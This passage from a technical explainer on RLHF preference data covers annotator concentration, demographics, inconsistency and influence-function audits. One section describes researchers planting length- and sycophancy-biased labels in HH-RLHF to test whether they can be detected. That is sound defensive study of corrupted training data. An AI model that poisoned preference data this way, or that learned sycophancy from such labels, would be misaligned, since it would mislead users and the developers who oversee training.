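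The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into every possible pair of responses. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. If a topic has 72 comparisons, they could therefore all come from one person ranking nine responses to each of two prompts.

### Why the count has to be done within each topic

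An effective number for the whole dataset can hide a topic that depends on two people. Suppose 400 annotators give 250 labels each. The dataset's effective number is 400, the highest possible. Fifty of its 100,000 comparisons concern inheritance law, and two annotators who used to work in that field gave 24 of them each, while two others gave one each. Within the topic, the effective number is

$$\frac{1}{2\,(0.48)^2+2\,(0.02)^2}\approx 2.2$$

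This can easily happen without anyone intending it. Annotators often write their own prompts, and different people ask about different things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) grouped participants' opening prompts into 22 topics. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and people in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. Most small clusters of similar prompts were still at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. But PRISM limited each participant to about six conversations, and a dataset without such a limit could be much less mixed.

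The way a company assigns work can have the same effect. Anthropic regularly sent its high-priority tasks to about 30 selected workers. Its other workers mainly got "red-team" tasks, in which they tried to make the model say harmful things. The helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF therefore probably came from a smaller group than the harmlessness labels. A reward model trained on both would learn what counts as helpful largely from one set of people and as harmful partly from another.

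If a single AI judge supplies all the labels, the effective number of annotators is one for every topic, however many labels there are. Adding people changes this very little unless they supply a large share of the labels. With 90% of the labels from one judge and the rest split equally among a thousand people, the effective number is 1.23. A panel of several models raises the effective number, but by less than it seems if the models learned from similar data and make the same mistakes.

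When one language model supplies every label, the effective number of annotators is one. The model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so its choices may be closer to average opinion than those of a randomly chosen annotator. But all its labels share the same biases, and there are no other labels to offset them.

### Who the annotators were

Figures for six well-known pools of annotators are public, though incomplete. The pools behind InstructGPT and HH-RLHF date from 2022, but they still matter because later developers copied their methods and researchers continue to train on HH-RLHF.

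| Pool | People | Location and recruitment | Background | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 40 | Upwork and Scale AI; mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Of 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American; about three quarters were under 35 | – |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | At least 143 | US; Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | 82% of general workers and 68% of selected workers were white; no selected worker was over 54 | About 20 people gave about 80% of the data at one stage |
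| HelpSteer (2023) | 200 | Scale AI | – | – |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 | US; Scale AI | – | – |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries; Prolific | English speakers; skewed towards white, Western and educated people | Median of 19 comparisons each |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India; a data labelling platform | A subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Median of 67 comparisons each |

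*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) gives the headcount for InstructGPT. *HelpSteer* (2023), the NVIDIA paper that introduced the first HelpSteer dataset, names the vendor, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the headcounts for both HelpSteer datasets.

For HH-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators, but this matches only the number of general workers in Anthropic's demographic survey, which 28 selected workers also answered. The public files don't record who gave each label, so outsiders can't calculate the effective number of annotators, but they can work out an upper limit. Suppose the 20 most active workers split their 80% of the labels equally, 4% each, and a huge number of others gave the rest. The effective number would be $1/(20\times 0.04^2)$, or about 31. As long as the 20 gave 80% of the labels,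 a less equal split within either group would lower it, so the effective number at that stage of the project was at most about 31, however many people took part.

PRISM is at the other extreme. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 7,978 of its conversations, from 1,396 people who each had at most seven. Even the most unequal split that fits these figures gives an effective number of annotators of nearly 1,180, weighted by conversations. Community Alignment also looks well spread, because its mean of 65 comparisons per person is close to its median of 67. If a few people had done most of the work, the mean would be far higher than the median. A few people could still have given most of the labels on a particular topic, but both datasets record who gave each label, so anyone can check.

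Little comparable information exists for recent commercial models. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Whether annotators' backgrounds matter

A concentrated pool of annotators can do harm because people want different things. According to earlier research that Xu and colleagues cite, annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes. It is harder to determine whether differences of opinion follow nationality, gender and other characteristics that a developer could use to balance a pool.

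PRISM provides some evidence that a model's ranking depends on who rates it. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models by participants' ratings, then repeated the ranking for separate groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret because random samples of 100 people also gave noisy results that barely separated the top ten models. Some regional groups are small, so part of their difference is probably the same kind of noise.

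In a second experiment with the same data, the researchers drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, used each group's average ratings to choose one model, and measured how well everybody else liked that model. The smaller the group, the more likely it was to choose a model that the wider population liked less. When the researchers drew 100 American men, the choice tended to be worse for people who were not men. Drawing 100 white Americans gave slightly better results for the population as a whole than drawing 100 representative Americans, but worse results for people who were not white. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it was among the candidates.

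PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so differences between groups are mixed up with differences in what those groups asked. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using a subset with equal numbers of each type of conversation. DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings by Aroyo and colleagues, avoids it by having many people of known backgrounds rate the same conversations.

Demographics look less useful in studies that predict individual people's labels. For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how particular annotators would judge a text. The models did reasonably well when given an identifier for each annotator and examples of that person's earlier labels. With only characteristics such as age and gender, they usually did worse, and they did not learn patterns that carried over to new annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues had already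 warned in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) against assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. However, *Beyond Demographics* cites a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identifiers did. Part of this conflict may arise because an identifier helps only if the model has seen enough of that person's labels.

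Real differences between groups can still be poor predictors of individual preferences. Suppose people in one country choose the warmer of two replies 55% of the time on average, and people in another country 45%. Within each country, individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With equal numbers from both, nationality explains only $5^2/(5^2+20^2)$, or 6%, of the variation between people, so it is nearly useless for guessing what a given annotator wants. But a reward model would learn to favour the warmer reply from the first country's labels and the cooler reply from the second's.

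Balancing a pool of annotators by nationality would correct for the difference between nationalities but leave the other 94% of the variation to chance. Only adding more annotators would reduce the effect of chance. A pool of five could match the population on gender and age, and its labels could still depend on one person's taste.

Knowing who the annotator is doesn't always help much either. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long answers, but could not estimate these tastes well from a median of six conversations per person. Personal information improved predictions of people's later choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everybody's shared preferences. They also describe a follow-up study that re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later,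 in which training on a person's own data was only marginally better than training on pooled data.

On many ordinary prompts, replacing one annotator with another probably wouldn't change much, because most people prefer a correct and readable answer. But an average over all prompts can hide large effects on contested ones. In PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, and their preferences differed even though the subject was the same. Relying on a handful of annotators is riskiest on topics like this one.

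### The "delve" hypothesis

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than most people do. A popular explanation makes two claims. The first is that preference labels taught the models to use these words. The second is that the annotators preferred the words because companies had hired them in countries where the words are common in formal English. If both claims are true, a small group's habits would be shaping what everyone who uses a chatbot reads.

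In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward found signs in Meta's Llama models that RLHF might contribute to the overuse of words such as "delve". They then asked 201 people in India to choose between versions of scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. Half of the 30 main pairs had "delve" in the first sentence. The experiment was inconclusive because participants seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words.

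*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment that came closer to annotators' working conditions. Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from English-using countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. The participants tended to prefer versions containing certain overused words, so labels from people like them could teach a model to use such words.

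The second part remains a guess. Neither experiment included a comparison group from, say, Britain or the United States, where readers might have chosen the same versions because they sounded more polished. A proper test would show the same pairs to speakers of several varieties of English, then train a model on each group's labels and count the words each model uses. The little public information about OpenAI's early annotators doesn't clearly point to African English either. Only one of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered the survey gave an African nationality, Zimbabwean. The people who labelled data for later versions of ChatGPT may have been quite different.

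### Annotators who disagree with themselves

So far we have treated each annotator as having one opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They compared ratings the same person gave to nearly identical material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. They found that 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

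Some of the differences are very large. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably conclude that the person had no real preference to report. In PluriHarms, one annotator scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

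How widespread this is depends on whether it is measured per annotator or across all pairs. The paper reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, but that 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. If everyone had contributed the same number of pairs, a median of 56% would imply an overall rate of at least 28%. A minority of relatively consistent people therefore probably supplied a large share of the pairs, which is another example of the concentration problem.

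Discarding the labels of inconsistent annotators changes the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

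Consistency may also be partly a side effect of strictness. Someone who rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely differ from their earlier rating by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale often will. A filter for consistency would then keep the strictest annotators, whether or not they thought harder about their answers. This could account for some of the negative correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating.

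Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. The researchers didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model. PluriHarms contains ratings of prompts, and choices between two responses may be more consistent.

The 18.6% matters because filtering is routine. Wang and colleagues report that they excluded about half of the annotations collected for HelpSteer2. They also removed about 10% of the samples because annotators differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. That rule removes the samples whose labels depend most on who the annotators are. An auditor should therefore calculate the effective number of annotators from the labels that remain after filtering, and check whether filtering has changed the majority verdict on any important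 topic.

### What annotators are for

Whether a concentrated or unrepresentative pool of annotators is a fault depends on why the developer asked people for labels. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

On the view Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to more cases than its staff have time for. InstructGPT is the clearest example, because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". On this view, it makes sense to screen annotators for agreement with the researchers and to overrule them. An unrepresentative pool is no problem in itself, and one well-trained annotator could label a whole topic. The labels only need to match what the developer would have chosen, which staff can check by labelling a sample themselves. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, which would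 have been disappointing if Anthropic had wanted them to play this role.

Annotators may instead provide evidence about something the developer doesn't know. Coyne places HH-RLHF in this category, because Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether some advice is dangerous, the developer needs annotators with expertise and a range of experience, since people in different situations notice different harms. The annotators also need to judge independently. If five people are each right 70% of the time and independently give one label each, the majority is right 84% of the time. If one of them instead supplies eight of twelve labels, all with the same answer, that person decides the majority and accuracy falls to 70%.

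A developer who wants to know what a community thinks needs something closer to an opinion poll. The annotators should resemble the community, and the developer should keep the split in their answers instead of reducing it to the majority answer, because disagreement is part of the finding. Twenty prolific crowdworkers in the United States are a poor sample of the people who use a chatbot, even if each of them is careful and honest.

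On the third view, annotators have the authority to help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects, much as a legislature or a jury does. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group can acquire it only if its members are chosen at random or are otherwise representative, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Having a few annotators supply most of the labels is then a defect even when the labels are sensible, just as it would be if one juror cast eight of twelve votes. PRISM's British and American samples and the balanced part of Community Alignment come closest to such a group, but their members took part in research projects, and no company promised to follow their choices.

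The three views also differ on AI judges. A single model that applies a company's written rules can be a good extension of that company's judgement, but as evidence its labels are only one opinion. The model has no authority of its own, but it can carry out decisions made by people who do. Coyne gives the example of Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group of people chooses the principles and a model applies them. The effective number of labellers is still one, so it is more useful to count the people who wrote the rules.

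Developers often mix these views without noticing. Instructions that ask for the most "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer leave annotators to guess whether they should follow company policy, their own judgement or public opinion. Some of their disagreement may come from guessing differently. Mixing views can also be incoherent, because a company can't claim that its annotators speak for the public if it dismissed those who disagreed with its staff. Coyne recommends choosing a view separately for each aspect of behaviour. A company might enforce its own policy on legal risks, consult experts about medical accuracy, and let a representative group decide contested moral questions.

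None of the three views justifies a preference for religious condolences that rests on eight labels from one person. The developer never adopted that preference as its own, one opinion is weak evidence about anyone else's, and nobody chose this annotator to represent the bereaved. If the developer then says its chatbot reflects what people prefer, it engages in what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", shifting responsibility for the behaviour to a public it never consulted.

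## Estimating how much each label matters

Retraining a reward model without each annotator in turn takes a lot of compute, and doing the same for each label takes far more. A set of 15,000 comparisons would require 15,001 training runs, one with all the data and 15,000 that each leave out one comparison. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing each comparison.

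### Giving one label slightly less weight

The method reduces one label's weight in training by a tiny amount, works out how the fitted parameters would shift, and extrapolates to removing the label completely. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on comparison $i$ and $L(\theta)$ the total loss over all comparisons. If comparison $i$ has weight $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, training minimises $L(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$. At the minimum the slope is zero:

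$$\nabla L(\theta)-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)=0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes with each parameter. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the parameters have to shift to keep this equation true. Differentiating it at $\varepsilon=0$ gives the rate at which they shift:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

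Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Where the loss curves sharply, the other labels constrain the parameters, so removing one label barely moves them, but the same removal moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

Removing the label completely corresponds to $\varepsilon=1$. The auditor also has to choose a target $f(\theta)$, the result whose change is of interest. It could be one response's score, the loss on a set of test comparisons, or the probability of a refusal. The estimated effect of removing comparison $i$ on the target is then

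$$\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

(Some papers define influence as the effect of adding weight, which reverses the sign.)

The condolence topic has a single parameter, the gap $g$. If the target is the gap itself, $\nabla f=1$. The fitted chance that the religious reply wins is 10/12, or 5/6. Each of the ten labels for the religious reply has a gradient of −1/6, and each of the two for the secular reply has a gradient of +5/6. Each comparison adds $\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac5{36}$ to the Hessian, so $H=12\cdot\tfrac5{36}=\tfrac53$. The estimates are

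$$\text{removing a religious label: }\ \tfrac35\cdot\big(-\tfrac16\big)=-0.10\qquad\qquad\text{removing a secular label: }\ \tfrac35\cdot\tfrac56=+0.50$$

The exact changes are −0.105 and +0.69. A minority label matters more because the model gave it a low probability, and low-probability labels have large gradients. The estimate of its effect is also less accurate, because removing one of only two secular labels is not a small change.

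On the topic with 10,000 comparisons, split 6,000 to 4,000, the Hessian is 2,400 and a majority label has a gradient of −0.4. Removing that label moves the gap by about −0.00017, a six-hundredth of the effect of removing a religious condolence label. The gradient is larger here than in the condolence topic, so the smaller effect is due entirely to the larger Hessian.

In a reward model, the gradient of a comparison is

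$$\nabla\ell_i=-(1-p_i)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y_c)-\nabla r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance the model gives to the annotator's choice. A training comparison therefore has the most influence on a test comparison when the model gets both of them wrong and the same parameters separate the responses in each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the equivalent expression for DPO, with log-probabilities in place of scores.

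### Adding up eight labels

When the target is a score gap, an auditor can estimate the effect of removing a group of labels by adding up the estimates for the individual labels. For the eight labels from the dominant condolence annotator, the sum is −0.80, but the true change is −1.61. The estimate would leave a gap of 0.81, with the religious reply winning 69% of the time. In fact, the two replies are tied without that annotator.

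The error arises because the loss gets flatter as labels are removed, so each removal has a larger effect than the one before. Removing the first religious label moves the gap by 0.105 and removing the eighth moves it by 0.405, but the estimate is 0.10 for each. The error is worse for the two secular labels, whose summed estimate is +1.0. Without them, the religious reply has won every comparison, so the fitted gap has no upper limit.

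A common correction, the one-step Newton approximation, uses the curvature of only the remaining labels. For the condolences it gives −2.4, which overshoots because the curvature changes as the gap moves. The two standard approximations therefore estimate one annotator's effect at from half to one and a half times the true value.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested group estimates on logistic regressions, which have the same kind of loss as the Bradley-Terry model. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, so that removing them would change the model a lot. They then retrained the model without each group. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually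 understated the size of the effect.

Koh and colleagues' mathematical analysis is less encouraging than their experiments. It shows that the estimate understates the effect of a removal more when few similar examples remain, as is usual for a topic with few labels. They also constructed cases in which the estimate has the wrong sign, and they left open whether the good rankings would hold for neural networks.

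They also studied individual crowdworkers in MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, each with one sentence written by a worker. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence on test performance. The most prolific worker had written 35,000 examples, and performance got worse when the researchers removed all of these. The model was simple, and writing sentences is a different task from choosing between responses. Still, the effective number of annotators summarises people's shares of the data, and a person's share is evidently not the same as their effect on the model.

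### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column per parameter. Developers often train reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters. A LoRA reward model built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 may have 42 million added parameters, and its Hessian would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

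Nobody needs the whole table, only its inverse multiplied by a gradient. One approach, the conjugate gradient method, treats this as a system of equations and improves a guess step by step, without ever writing the Hessian down. *DataInf* (2023) replaces the inverse with a formula. Let $v_j$ be the gradient of comparison $j$, and let $\lambda$ be a small positive number. For the average loss over $n$ comparisons,

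$$H^{-1}\approx\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(I-\frac{v_jv_j^\top}{\lambda+v_j^\top v_j}\Big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term, divided by $\lambda$, is the exact inverse of a simple matrix built from one comparison. The formula averages these inverses, whereas the correct procedure averages the matrices and then inverts the result. The two differ: for the numbers 1 and 4, the average of the inverses is 0.625 and the inverse of the average is 0.4. In return, the whole calculation reduces to multiplying gradients together, which computers do quickly.

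The damping term $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from becoming very large where the loss is flat. But the loss is also flat on topics with few labels, so damping can make influential labels there look unimportant. Suppose the twelve condolence comparisons sit in a dataset of 100,000 and the gap has its own parameter. The average loss then has a curvature of about 0.000017 along that parameter. Adding a damping of 0.01 makes the curvature appear about 600 times larger, so the estimated influence of each condolence label is about 600 times too small. In a real network topics share parameters, so the distortion could be much milder. Some damping is also realistic, because stopping training early limits how far rare labels can move a model. An auditor interested in rare topics should still try several values of $\lambda$.

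A cruder shortcut, called gradient similarity, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves only the overlap between two gradients. This discards the part of the formula that depends on how many other labels cover a topic. In the example above, it would give a majority label on the large topic 2.4 times the influence score of one about condolences.

Storing the gradients is a separate obstacle. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* that the gradients of 100,000 comparisons, at 160 megabytes each, would fill 15.6 terabytes. They compress each gradient to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the total to 24.4 gigabytes. To do this, they shuffle the gradient's 42 million numbers, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, group them into 65,536 bins and add up the numbers in each bin.

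This works because the random signs cancel out the errors on average. If a bin contains $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one gradient and $b_1$ and $b_2$ from another, with signs $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

$$(s_1a_1+s_2a_2)(s_1b_1+s_2b_2)=a_1b_1+a_2b_2+s_1s_2\,(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)$$

The first two terms are the product the auditor wants. The last is positive or negative with equal probability, so it averages zero.

Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. Uncompressed *DataInf* took 28.8 hours. Compression saves more time when an auditor tests many targets, because the compressed training gradients can be reused for each one. In the researchers' tests, compression barely changed how well the method found biased labels.

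Newer methods store even less. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes LoRIF, which cuts the numbers stored per layer for each example from 1,024 to 64. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that its rankings are closer to the reference rankings than those of other methods using the same storage, on models with one to 32 billion parameters. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small model to predict influence rankings directly. Tests of these methods mostly show agreement with an estimate that takes more computation, which may itself be wrong. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that preserving the products of gradients does not guarantee preserving influence, because influence also depends on the inverse Hessian.

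### Finding biased labels in HH-RLHF

Min and colleagues tested whether they could use influence to find bad labels they had planted. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and, in a fifth of them, made the longer response the winner. The longer response had often won already, so this reversed only 984 labels, or 6.56% of the total. In a second set of 15,000, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response, using ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each set.

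The target was the loss on comparisons that showed the opposite tendency. For length, these were 2,629 comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter response. For sycophancy, they were 171 comparisons in which annotators preferred the less sycophantic response. A training label is suspicious if removing it would reduce this loss.

| Method | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
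| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the target comparisons (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest target comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

AUC here is the chance that a random reversed label looks more suspicious than a random unreversed one. At the same false-alarm rate, influence also caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini did when asked to judge the responses.

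Even with an AUC of 0.80, a person checking the flagged labels would find that most had not been reversed. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, the method also had to flag about a third of all the others. The resulting list has roughly 5,500 comparisons, of which 790 (14%) have reversed labels, about twice the proportion in a random list. Some of the false alarms may be mistakes by the original annotators, since HH-RLHF already contained errors.

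To check for such mistakes, the researchers trained on the original labels, took the 100 most suspicious comparisons, and had four people judge them again without seeing the labels. Two of the four had co-written the paper.

| Comparisons | Judges disagreed with the label | Agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: 100 most suspicious | 55 | 36 | 9 |
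| Sycophancy: 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Min and colleagues call the labels in the first column "mislabeled". Some clearly were, because the chosen response contained false information. But in other cases the four new judges may have disagreed with the original judge because their tastes differed, and they also disagreed with a third of the random labels in the sycophancy set. The top of the list is still a much better place to look for errors than a random sample.

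They also reversed the most suspicious labels in the length experiment and retrained. The last column below combines the two test sets, weighted by size.

| Training data | Shorter response preferred | Longer response preferred | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% of labels reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
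| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points on comparisons where people preferred the shorter response, but every figure in the last column is below the 50% expected from guessing. The reversals changed how the reward model treated length, but the results don't show that it became good at recognising helpful responses. Combined accuracy did rise in the sycophancy experiment, from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 comparisons. In both experiments, the new model was also tested partly on the comparisons used to choose which labels to reverse.

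### Choosing the target

When Min and colleagues replaced the length target with comparisons in which annotators had preferred the longer response, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.202, about as far below 0.5 as it had been above. Labels that had looked harmful now looked helpful, because influence measures help or harm only in relation to the target. If a developer's target contains a bias, the labels flagged as harmful will therefore be the ones that oppose that bias.

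The target also has to resemble the training data. With 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was more helpful, the AUC was 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations and are more varied than those in HH-RLHF, and a more recent model wrote the responses.

The size of the target matters less, since about 50 comparisons from the same source worked nearly as well as the full target. For the condolence topic, though, 50 is four times as many comparisons as the training data contain. An auditor who had collected that many good ones might do better to train on them.

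Min and colleagues suggest also using these estimates to show annotators how their judgement differs from an expert's. In a simulation, an imaginary annotator, Bob, labelled 8,218 comparisons, and an expert, Alice, labelled 432. They weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently, and initially agreed about 73% of the time. A program then adjusted Bob's weights according to which of his labels helped or harmed the reward model on Alice's comparisons, and their agreement rose by 15.8%. Real annotators don't have four weights to adjust, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the same feedback would help people.

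### Using influence to discard data

If influence identifies harmful labels, deleting them should produce a better reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this on about 8,500 comparisons of very short summaries from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA and estimated influence by the conjugate gradient method, using 100 comparisons as the target. They ranked the comparisons by influence, by gradient similarity and at random, then removed some according to each ranking and retrained the model.

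Removing the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5%. The gain was not statistically significant, as expected with a test set of 1,000 comparisons, which gives accuracy a margin of error of about three points. Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at finding harmful comparisons.

Removing helpful comparisons had a much larger effect. Deleting the 30% rated most helpful by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting the top 30% by influence reduced it only to about 56%, so gradient similarity, the cruder method, was better at identifying the labels that accuracy depended on.

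Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that curvature matters for recognising harmful labels and not for helpful ones. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the two methods selected largely the same comparisons as the worst but differed on the best. If the harmful comparisons were nearly the same, removing them should have had nearly the same effect, and the small advantage of influence may just be noise. To save computation, the researchers also left out the posts that the summaries described. The reward model therefore had to judge each summary without its source, which limits how much any selection of labels could have helped.

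Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the labels with medium estimated influence were the best ones to keep. They estimated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback comparisons on two small models trained with DPO, divided the comparisons into three equal groups by influence, and continued training on each group separately. The middle group steadily improved the models' results on 300 test comparisons, while the low-influence group made them worse. The high-influence group helped at first, but then the test loss rose because training enlarged the reward differences for a few pairs and shrank them for many others.

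Their "exact" influence scores set the Hessian to the identity, so they are really gradient similarity. Calculating them still took about ten hours for the larger model, which had one billion parameters, so the researchers developed a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines the reward difference the model already gives a pair with the change in the pair's loss after some training on the target data, and it keeps pairs in the middle range on both. Training on the 50% to 64% of the data selected this way raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it.

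The selected comparisons differed from model to model and overlapped most within a family of models. A label that matters a lot to one company's model may therefore matter little to another's, even if both use the same dataset. The procedure also has a drawback for rare topics, which win rates on general prompts would not show. A lone label that contradicts the rest of the data could easily fall at one of the extremes, and a filter that keeps the middle would delete it.

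### Searching for the few labels that reverse a result

An auditor with no suspicious annotator or known bias to start from may still want to know whether a result depends on any small set of labels. Checking every set is impossible, since 57,477 votes form 1.65 billion pairs alone. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) uses influence estimates to find a good candidate. A set's estimated influence is the sum of the estimates for its data points, so the candidate of a given size consists of the points with the most damaging individual estimates.

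*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene activity and describes how the search works. The analyst sorts the data points by estimated influence, then adds up the estimates, starting with the most damaging, until the total exceeds the result. The analyst can then drop those points and refit the model to check whether the result changes.

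Broderick and colleagues could overturn several published economics results by removing less than 1% of the data. Ordinary standard errors did not reflect this sensitivity, which does not disappear in large samples. Suppose a million votes between two models split 501,500 to 498,500. The score gap is 0.006 and its standard error is 0.002, so the lead is statistically significant. Yet dropping 3,001 of the winner's votes, 0.3% of the total, puts the other model ahead. A larger sample reduces the standard error, but the share of votes that must be dropped to reverse the result depends only on the winner's percentage margin.

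For the condolence topic, removing nine religious labels reverses the preference, but the search would lead an analyst to conclude that no removal could. The gap is 1.61 and each religious label contributes an estimated 0.10, so by this estimate it would take 17 removals to reverse the preference, and only ten religious labels exist. Removing just one is enough to make the gap statistically insignificant, as the lower end of the 95% interval falls from 0.09 to −0.03.

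*Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* shows that such searches can miss fragility even in simple linear regression. One cause is masking, in which several data points have a large effect together but none looks important alone. If a search finds a set of points and refitting without them changes the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile, but a failed search doesn't show that it is robust.

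### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the search to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, uses a Bradley-Terry model to give each language model a single score, then ranks them by score. For a pair of neighbouring models, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two scores, dropped the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking exactly. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

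| Ranking | Judge | Removals that changed first place | Share | Leader unchanged after dropping 1% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% of trials |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100% |
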